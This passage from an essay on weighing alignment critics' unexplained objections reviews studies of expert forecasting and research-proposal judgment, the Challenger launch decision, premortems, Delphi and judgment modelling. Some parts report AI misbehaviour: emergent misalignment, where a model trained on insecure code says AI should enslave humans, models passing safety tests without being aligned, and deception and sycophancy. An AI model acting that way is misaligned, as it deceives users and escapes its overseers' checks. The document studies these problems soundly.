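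Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also misread the shape of the curve that benchmark scores follow. Early on, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can precede a rapid climb. Mistakes like these spoil many forecasts at once, so the long list of misses reflects far fewer independent errors than it seems to.

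Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The forecasters were close on most of the other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on one that tests hacking skill. Todd's forecasts also improved after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025.

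### What errors about speed mean for safety methods

An expert can be bad at forecasting when AI will be able to do something and still be good at judging whether a safety method will fail. Suppose a critic thinks a method will break once models can plan around their overseers, which she expects in six years. If progress is twice as fast as she thinks, the method will break in three. She will have been right that the method would fail despite getting the date wrong, and the team will have half as long to find a replacement.

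Some objections do depend on the kind of judgment that went wrong. The AI researchers who answered "2054" knew current methods well, and were in effect predicting that those methods would not reach that milestone for decades. A critic who dismisses a plan because it needs AI assistants that can find subtle errors in a proof, or carry out a month of research, is making the same kind of prediction, and the recent record is a good reason to discount it.

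The forecasting errors about mathematics and coding don't bear directly on the objection that a capable system still won't do what its developers intend. Faster progress makes that objection more urgent to check, because a team that expected to test its method on several more generations of models may have fewer years to do so.

It helps to ask whether the critic's doubt is about what training will produce or about how clever the model will be, even if she can't say more than that. In the opening case, the worry seems to be that truthfulness won't carry over to hard questions, which is a doubt about what training produces.

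### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

The longest public argument over an alignment critic's record began in 2022, when Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. By then Eliezer Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought many readers, especially newcomers, were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

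Garfinkel gave six examples, two of which he considered clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. Around 2001, he expected that between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans.

Garfinkel called his next three complaints disputable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and using little computing power to write a self-improving AI, which would soon have enormous consequences. By the early 2010s he had also put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent, based on arguments that Garfinkel considered full of gaps. And he had relied on "coherence arguments", which use the mathematics of expected utility to infer how a powerful AI will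 behave. Several researchers think these arguments establish very little. The sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Critics replied that admitting this didn't fix the problem. One pointed out that Yudkowsky had long disowned everything he wrote before about 2002, that he had presented the 2001 forecast as only a guess, and that anyone could assemble an equally embarrassing list about any other prominent figure. This commenter also thought Yudkowsky was right in the three disputable cases. Someone else answered that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. That seems correct, although it also matters whether Yudkowsky learned from his, and the two sides disagreed about that too.

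A more basic weakness of the list is that it includes only Yudkowsky's false alarms and overconfident claims. It omits the times he was right, including when he correctly saw nothing to fear, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. The examples are also predictions about technology rather than judgments of particular alignment proposals, and his skill at the two may differ.

Ngo made the most interesting objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that people who break new ground make large claims, some of which will be wrong, and that most people without such failures have never claimed anything large. Scoring people this way therefore rewards those who say little or repeat a consensus. Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which of the many possible ideas and arguments to take seriously,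 not what probability to hold. On that basis, he would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's.

Garfinkel answered that being original and giving reliable probabilities are separate qualities. He said people had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5 per cent or 99. Another commenter pointed out that a 99.99 per cent chance of AI killing everyone would reduce the value of preventing other catastrophes to a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, while a chance under 50 per cent would leave more than half of that value.

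Ngo replied with his own calculation, in which Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research and Ngo is 10 per cent sure. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be would cut his figure to 45 per cent. If they then give that figure 30 per cent of the weight and Ngo's the rest, they get 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10 = 20.5 per cent. This is about twice Ngo's figure, and Ngo thought that a factor of two rarely changes which alignment projects deserve funding.

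But a factor of two can easily change what a research team does. In the earlier example of a 2.5-month search for flaws, the search was worth doing only if the chance of failure exceeded about 42 per cent. Ngo's defence also works best for a critic who supplies ideas. An unexplained objection supplies only the suggestion that the team should look harder at this plan. Ngo's view supports looking harder but gives no reason to adopt the critic's number.

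Garfinkel later thought that he should have either defended his overall claim about deference properly or offered the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also thought he should have explained that the examples were the ones that came to mind after he had formed a bad impression from old essays and mailing lists. He would have added caveats to the coherence example or dropped it. He still defended the nanotechnology example, because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's present view of AI, and he still believed that people should discuss influential thinkers' records openly.

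He also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, a point that applies to any veteran critic. Someone may be early because they were right before the evidence came in, or because they are too easily convinced. Pioneers may also grow attached to their theories.

### What later events have settled

Both clear failures happened before Garfinkel wrote about them. Since then, the evidence against the basement scenario has grown. Progress has continued to depend on very large amounts of computing power, and AI became a huge business before any sudden leap. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. A sudden leap could still come.

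Yudkowsky has done better on how soon AI would become good at mathematics. By early 2022 he and Christiano had publicly forecast whether an AI could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, with Yudkowsky giving it at least 16 per cent and Christiano 8. Both were higher than the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favoured Yudkowsky's forecast. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is a modest gain from a single question, which concerned AI's capabilities rather than whether anyone can align it.

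His near-certainty of catastrophe is still unscored. If it is correct, nobody will be left to give him credit for it.

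## How well AI researchers judge research proposals

Several recent studies have asked AI researchers to judge research plans or ideas from written descriptions. Some measured how often the experts agreed, and others measured how often their predictions were right. A team needs to know which one a study measured, because critics who learned from the same essays can agree and all be wrong.

### Agreement among safety researchers

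In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judge 135 short proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 research questions. Four researchers read the three proposals for each question and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so persuading a partner couldn't raise the agreement rate. Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence in a judgment made after discussion, when it reached 68 per cent.

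That figure rests on about 60 comparisons, fewer than a fifth of the total, and a single researcher supplied about half of them. Strongly confident judgments agreed with colleagues' 59 per cent of the time before anyone talked, so the further rise could be luck. The result also doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein's advice to ignore how sure a judge feels. People will be both confident and unanimous about a plainly weak proposal, and their agreement doesn't show that confident people are better at predicting what will work.

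To get clear cases for testing AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that researchers agree on these 77 per cent of the time. Safety researchers can therefore recognise a large difference in quality, at least as their colleagues see it, but a team can seldom limit its decisions to such clear cases.

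The researchers also worked quickly, spending about six minutes on each proposal individually and four more discussing it. A critic who has studied a plan for a week may well do better. The AI-written proposals do not fully explain the low agreement. In a side experiment that compared them with reworded human proposals, agreement was again around 50 per cent, though the researchers did not discuss those proposals or report their confidence.

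### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and ease of completion | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
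| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The disagreement in the opening case, about whether truthfulness will carry over from easy questions to hard ones, belongs in the first row. But a critic who can't explain her objection may have misread the plan, and nobody will notice if the team asks only for her verdict. Asking her to describe the plan in her own words takes a few minutes and could save a month of searching.

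The second row describes a different problem, because a critic who finds a plan dull or unimportant isn't predicting that it will fail. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step, while her colleague marked it down for lacking novelty. Neither changed their ranking. Someone who recorded only that the colleague disliked the proposal could easily have mistaken this for doubt about whether it would work.

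A further check suggests that such preferences are common. Baig and colleagues had several AI models compare the proposals in each pair on importance, novelty and how likely a small team was to finish the work. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models rated as more novel, and also the one rated as harder to finish. If those ratings are roughly right, the researchers' scores would be poor forecasts of success.

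### What agreement says about accuracy

Nobody carried out any of the 135 proposals, so no one knows which researchers were right. Low agreement doesn't prove that the researchers had no skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers each pick it 62 per cent of the time, making their mistakes independently. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.62² + 0.38² = 53 per cent of the time.

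By the same arithmetic, two researchers who agree 77 per cent of the time could each be right 87 per cent of the time, or only 13 per cent, since people who are usually wrong agree as often as people who are usually right. This calculation assumes that they make mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, they could agree often at almost any level of accuracy.

AI models' scores on the 92 pairs have the same limitation, because they measure how often a model matches researchers' preferences. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when it did less reasoning. The others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

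Like people, the models made the mistake of answering an easier question than the one they were asked. When two proposals addressed the same research question, the models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the research question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 such pairs.

### Judging a plan without seeing the results

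*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments closer to objections. The study used an AI model to reduce papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to proposals without results. Twelve machine-learning researchers read the hypothesis and planned experiments in 327 of these proposals, one researcher per proposal. They judged whether each plan was sound, meaning that its experiments could properly test the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

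The conference's own reviewers had already scored the full papers for soundness, with the results in front of them. Ho and colleagues kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and had given a clearly high or low score. Their published figures imply these counts:

| | Researcher called the plan unsound | Researcher called the plan sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers scored the paper low | 191 | 17 | 208 |
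| Reviewers scored the paper high | 50 | 69 | 119 |
| Total | 241 | 86 | 327 |

If we take the reviewers' scores as correct, the researchers objected to the plans for 92 per cent of the weak papers and 42 per cent of the rest. An objection therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2.2, and raised the chance that a paper was weak from 64 per cent to 79 per cent. Approval was more informative, and lowered the chance to 20 per cent. The researchers rejected nearly three quarters of the plans, and a critic's approval tends to be more informative when she objects often.

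The comparison is still between two sets of opinions, although one was based on much more evidence. The AI model that shortened the papers may also have caused some of the 50 false alarms, since a plan can look unsound if the summary leaves out an important control. Ho and colleagues also removed the middling papers, so the researchers would probably do worse on an ordinary mixture.

Ho and colleagues also tested 12 AI models on all 1,099 plans in their collection. With ordinary instructions, the models objected to 26 per cent of the weak plans and 8 per cent of the strong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they objected to 80 per cent of the weak plans and 64 per cent of the strong ones, and the ratio fell to about 1.3. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan, weak or strong, so its objections gave no information about quality. A team that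 asks a critic to be as harsh as possible may likewise get more objections but learn less from each one.

### Predicting which idea will work better

A proper test of accuracy needs outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas that published papers had compared on the same tests, such as two ways of getting a model to break its rules. They recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics. Each researcher read descriptions with the results removed, predicted which idea had scored better, and wrote a reason, taking about nine minutes per pair.

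By majority vote, the five experts chose the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent). An AI system that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of earlier research got 29 right (64.4 per cent). With only 45 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 35 to 63 per cent for the experts and 50 to 77 per cent for the system. The experts may therefore have had some skill, and the gap between them and the system could be due to chance.

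Even so, the result is discouraging, because a majority vote should be more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each choose correctly 60 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time. The experts' score makes it unlikely that they were individually that accurate, unless they tended to make the same mistakes.

The experts did share some opinions. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69 per cent of the time, because each person's own vote helps decide it, but over 45 pairs the difference is too large to be luck. The experts were apparently responding to some of the same features, and those features didn't reveal which idea had worked. Mathematical complexity may have been one of them, since Wen and colleagues found that experts often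 favoured complicated ideas that did badly.

Taking only the best expert on each topic raises the score to 60 per cent, which Wen and colleagues treat as a ceiling on human performance. But they chose those experts using the same 45 pairs. If five people guessed at random on each topic, the best guesser on each would average about 69 per cent. A critic known for being right about a handful of plans may have been selected in the same way.

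An alignment critic may have an easier task than these experts, who were usually comparing two ideas that were both good enough to publish. Predicting which of two reasonable methods will score higher is harder than recognising a hopeless one. The study is therefore strongest as evidence against trusting a researcher's preference between two reasonable plans.

### Accurate predictions without usable reasons

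Wen and colleagues' full test had 1,585 pairs, so its results for AI models are much firmer than those for the experts. They trained one version of GPT-4.1 on pairs of ideas labeled with the winner but no explanation, and other versions on arguments that GPT-4.1 had written itself, after discarding any that reached the wrong answer.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) ran a similar comparison on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They took the written reasons from published papers that explained why one method had beaten another. They also trained a version on these reasons first, then rewarded it whenever its own reasoning led to a correct prediction.

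| How the model learned | Wen and colleagues | Mule and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | about 51% | 25% |
| From outcomes alone | 77% | 77% |
| From written reasons | about 48% | 38% |
| From written reasons, then rewards for correct predictions | not tested | 71% |

Both teams showed the model every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if it was right both times. A model that made a fresh random guess each time would score 25 per cent, so a score of 48 per cent does not mean that the model was only guessing.

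The models trained only on outcomes learned to predict results without being given explanations. So a judge may be accurate without having reasons to offer, as the critic in the opening case would claim about herself. But the comparison supports her claim less than it seems to, because the models learned from thousands of pairs with known results. That is an extreme example of the feedback Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, and the critic has had very little of it.

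The poor scores in the third row don't show that reasons are harmful. GPT-4.1 was a weak judge before training, so it may often have given bad reasons for the right answer. Mule and colleagues had only 170 examples with written reasons, compared with more than 10,000 with outcomes. Training with rewards also recovered most of the lost accuracy. The two methods they tried scored 67 and 62 per cent on Wen and colleagues' test, compared with 63 for training on outcomes alone.

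The reasons themselves are somewhat suspect. The model that scored 67 per cent gradually shortened its explanations until many were superficial, such as that one idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates. Another learned to repeat three or four sentences before giving its answer, yet both still predicted well. A team that refuted the stated reason would have learned almost nothing about whether the prediction was right. The same may be true when a critic gives a respectable reason because somebody insisted on one.

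All these models may have relied partly on text they were trained on. Mule and colleagues therefore tested theirs on research outside language processing, using papers from 2024 onwards, and the scores fell to between 41 and 49 per cent. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. It got 21 right (64 per cent), but 33 pairs are too few to rule out chance.

### How opinions changed after someone did the work

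Those unpublished ideas came from a research programme that compared experts' opinions of the same idea before and after someone tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with ideas that experts had already rated as written proposals, some by researchers and some by an AI model. They randomly assigned 43 of these to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. Other experts then rated the finished projects without knowing the source of each idea.

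Before the ideas were tested, the experts expected the AI's to work better, rating their effectiveness at 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. The final difference could be due to chance, but the fall in the AI's ratings was much too large for that. Experts had been impressed by something in the AI's ideas that did not hold up when the ideas were tested.

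Si and colleagues found only weak correlations in most cases between an idea's ratings before and after it was carried out. The stable average for human ideas doesn't show that experts judged them well, because some ideas rose and others fell, and the changes cancelled out. Among the AI's ideas, the ones that had seemed most exciting on paper even tended to excite reviewers less afterwards.

Part of this inconsistency arises because different experts scored the ideas before and after the projects were carried out, and they would have disagreed somewhat even if the work had revealed nothing new. The final ratings are also opinions, although those reviewers could see the results and the code. They noticed weaknesses that the earlier experts had missed, partly because a finished project gives a reviewer more to judge.

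The study's main lesson for a team with a critic is to expect some disappointment from a new plan that has impressed everyone on paper, whether or not the critic objects.

### Results that alignment researchers did not expect

Only six of the 43 ideas concerned safety, and evidence from alignment itself is thinner. The clearest example of experts failing to foresee a result comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

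Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers they asked found the real results highly surprising. Mixing them in was a sensible precaution, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it.

This result shows that most experts can miss a serious side effect of training, but one result can't show how often alignment researchers are wrong, especially since surprising findings attract more attention than expected ones. If the team in the opening case had asked ten colleagues about a similar training method and none had objected, that would have been weak evidence that the method was safe. A lone critic with a bad feeling might have been right, but nobody recorded such feelings beforehand, so we can't tell how many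 others would have been false alarms.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for remedies for ten known, measurable failures in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

The result doesn't measure the researchers' skill as critics, because inventing a remedy is different from judging someone else's. It concerns problems where an experiment can show whether a remedy worked. For these problems, running the experiment may be a better use of a team's time than asking a veteran which remedy looks promising. But no such experiment can settle the dispute over the plan in the opening case.

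None of these studies separates red-teamers from other researchers, and none tests objections that the critic couldn't explain. Wen and colleagues' experts wrote a reason for every prediction, and Baig and colleagues' researchers could comment on each proposal. So no one has yet measured how often critics are right when they object to an alignment proposal but can't explain why. Nearly all the known outcomes also come from existing models, so the studies are little evidence of how well anyone can foresee failures in far more capable ones.

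### Expert judgment based on evidence that outsiders cannot see

Companies already have to use this sort of judgment to make decisions about advanced models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a chain of claims to argue that its models' misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One claim is that a severe flaw affecting a model's behaviour across most situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed.

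Four weaker claims support this conclusion. Anthropic says that experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make such a flaw "unlikely". It says that experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the current models' training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, these arguments can justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that could recognise and pass every test might undermine several of these arguments at once, so somebody has to judge how likely that is.

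Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had much less faith in Anthropic's methods. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

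Jurkovic and colleagues based their opinion partly on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and outsiders have to take this on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

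These reviewers acted as the kind of trusted intermediary a critic needs when their reason is confidential. Their review is more useful to outsiders than an unexplained hunch from an equally able person, because someone else with access could check the same examples.

A second review gave readers more information about what had been withheld. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on far more internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic could again remove private information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. A critic bound by confidentiality could likewise tell the team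 how much of her objection rests on things she can't reveal.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can build safety standards on opaque judgment. Companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could check, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to do well on the tests. She thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" when the field has not settled what an auditor would measure.

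Her argument is strongest for public standards, which have to be convincing to people who don't know or trust the expert. A research team can accept much weaker evidence when deciding whether to spend a month looking for a flaw, since it knows the critic and loses only a month if she is wrong. But if the team later wants others to rely on its method, neither the critic's approval nor her objection can replace evidence.

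## Methods for drawing out and testing an unexplained objection

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The company made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, and no O-ring had flown colder than 53. Thiokol then reversed its advice, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony on how that happened.

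Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. He compared it to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. When others on the conference call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and said he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". He had seen a lot of black soot behind the seals after the 53-degree launch. Somebody replied that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75 degrees.

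During a half-hour break requested by Thiokol's managers, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night its engineers had to try to prove that it wasn't. He noticed this reversal only days later. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

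The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, saw the problem with asking for proof that the booster joints would fail. Five of the joints held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been mistaken. A critic can be right that a plan is dangerous even when nobody can prove it will fail, because a dangerous plan may still succeed.

Boisjoly's objection was only partly unexplained, since he had a mechanism, photographs and a temperature limit. The case also doesn't show how often such objections are right. As the essay *Hindsight bias* argues, preventing the disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the O-rings, which would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings. NASA had restricted launches in 1985 after a seal failed, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and all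 six landed safely. Commissions don't investigate safe landings, so people forget the dissenters who were wrong.

The Challenger case is better evidence about procedure. Under pressure to launch, Thiokol and NASA let the burden of proof shift during an argument. Hospitals that let a nurse call for an examination because of worry alone have decided in advance how much justification a concern needs. A research team can do the same by writing down what an objection will trigger before anyone raises one.

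### Interviewing the critic about past cases

Gary Klein's critical decision method is an interview for recovering cues that experts use but don't normally report. As described in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), the interviewer picks a real incident in which experience made a difference, preferably a recent one, and lets the expert tell the whole story with few interruptions. The two then build a timeline and mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed or where someone else might have acted differently. The interviewer waits until then to ask detailed questions about each point.

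The questions are easy to adapt for a critic:

| What the interviewer asks about | Example from the earlier studies | Question for an alignment critic |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | The colour of smoke, as a sign of how hot a fire was | What were you reading when the doubt began? |
| Similar cases | A commander moved a crowd back because he remembered a burning billboard falling into a street | Which earlier plan came to mind, and how did it end? |
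| Hypotheticals | What would have happened if the commander had not acted | What change to the plan would remove your doubt? |
| Missing information | Officers wanted to know more exactly where the enemy was | Which experimental result would you most like to see? |
| Novices' mistakes | How a less experienced officer would have behaved | What would a newcomer like about this plan? |

The critic in the opening case was asked directly what the plans she remembers have in common, and she could not say. An interviewer could instead take her through five of those plans one at a time, then look through the notes for a common feature.

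A critic's unexplained objection may be a response to a combination of signs. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) discusses nurses who watch newborn babies for a bowel infection that kills 20 to 40 per cent of those who develop it. The early signs may mean little separately but suggest trouble together, so a nurse who is asked which sign alarmed her may have no good answer.

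Training courses based on interviews like these tend to teach better than other courses, though the benefit varies a great deal. This suggests that the interviews recover something real, at least when the people interviewed are skilled. But the interviews cannot establish that someone is skilled, because a patient interviewer would also find cues in an unskilled critic's account of a plan. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service are poor guides to skill, and they call their own analysis of decision points "largely inferential".

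The team should treat a cue uncovered in interviews as a hypothesis. Suppose the interviews suggest that the critic distrusts plans in which the same people write the training examples and judge the results. Someone who doesn't know how past plans turned out can mark which ones had this feature, and the team can then count how many of those plans failed. The team should get the critic's verdict in writing before the interview, because explaining a judgment can make it worse.

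### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem mainly helps people who are reluctant to say what they know, whereas the critical decision method helps people who can't put it into words. Klein described the premortem in his 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

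In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planners of military air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise worked because it made criticism part of the assignment.

Writers on premortems often cite, and often misreport, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. But Klein's article reports a 30 per cent improvement in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons. *Multi-method approaches to develop and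 refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of health clinics, goes further and reports a 30 per cent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Collins describes one from 2010 in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among students judging a university's response to a security breach, and no difference between people who did the exercise alone and people who did it in groups.

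A drop in confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but it isn't evidence about a particular plan. Neither experiment compared a flawed plan with a sound one. If a premortem lowers confidence in both equally, the drop has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The most relevant test is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also summarises. Teams of four to six experienced managers and engineers spent 45 minutes looking for risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Teams that did a premortem found more of those problems than teams that brainstormed, and judges who scored the work blind also rated more of their risks as both creative and plausible. However, the experiment was small, with 101 people in about 20 teams, and every team worked on the same plan.

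The gain from a premortem may come from almost any exercise that makes people think hard about failure. In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) had 52 army cadets complete six field exercises in teams. They committed fewer fouls with a premortem than with the standard military procedure, and took no longer. But in a second experiment, the premortem did not produce significantly more reasons or solutions than asking for a worst-case scenario.

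People may also imagine the wrong kind of failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Those who imagined failing blamed more of it on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did no more to improve their results. An alignment team could fill its list of possible causes with budget cuts and late deliveries, and never examine the step where truthfulness has to carry over to hard questions.

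A team that has received an unexplained objection should ideally run the premortem with people who haven't heard it, since those who have may only elaborate on the critic's doubt. If three participants independently write down the same step, the team knows where to start looking.

### Judging alone, then together

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, protects first impressions in a similar way. Experts answer a question separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, often for several rounds. In a more recent version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each person privately gives the lowest and highest probabilities they find plausible, along with a best guess. The group discusses the differences without having to agree, and then everyone privately estimates again. A facilitator averages these second estimates.

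*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons and less accurate in one, again with two ties. The discussion groups that forecast replications for DARPA used IDEA and did nearly as well as the markets, but in the TASTE study of safety proposals, discussion did not clearly increase agreement.

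These methods can also hide the objection the team wanted to understand. Suppose four reviewers give a plan a 20 per cent chance of failure and the critic gives it 80. The average is 32 per cent, and the median is 20, the same as if she had agreed with the others. Averaging is sensible when nobody knows whose judgment is best, but a team that wants to learn whether her hunches are reliable has to record her first private answer as well as the group's final one.

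Teams can combine these methods. One project listed by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society used critical decision interviews to learn how nurses detect sepsis and a Delphi study to reach a consensus, then built a training course from the results. An alignment team could similarly interview a critic to identify the cues that prompted the objection, then ask other researchers separately which of those cues would worry them.

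### A formula fitted to the critic

If a critic can't explain her judgments, a statistician may be able to infer part of the explanation from the judgments themselves. Researchers list features that a proposal might have, such as how much it relies on human checking, and score a large set of old proposals on each feature. The critic rates how likely each proposal is to fail, and a regression finds the feature weights that best reproduce her ratings. This method doesn't require knowing whether the proposals actually failed, which makes it one of the few statistical tools available in alignment.

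In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) measured how much more accurate such a formula is than the judge because it is consistent. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had read the personality-test scores of 861 patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists' judgments correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the formulas fitted to those judgments at 0.31. The gain was small but appeared for most of the psychologists.

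Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that the exact weights hardly mattered, so the experts' main contribution was knowing what to look at. On Goldberg's data, random weights with the right signs did about as well as the fitted ones (0.30), and equal weights did better (0.34).

A standard result called the lens model equation shows when the formula will win:

judge's accuracy = G × E × J + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

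E is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes, and J is how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's ratings. G is how closely the two formulas agree. C is the correlation between the part of her ratings that her formula can't reproduce and the part of the outcomes that the best formula can't predict. Her formula alone has an accuracy of G × E.

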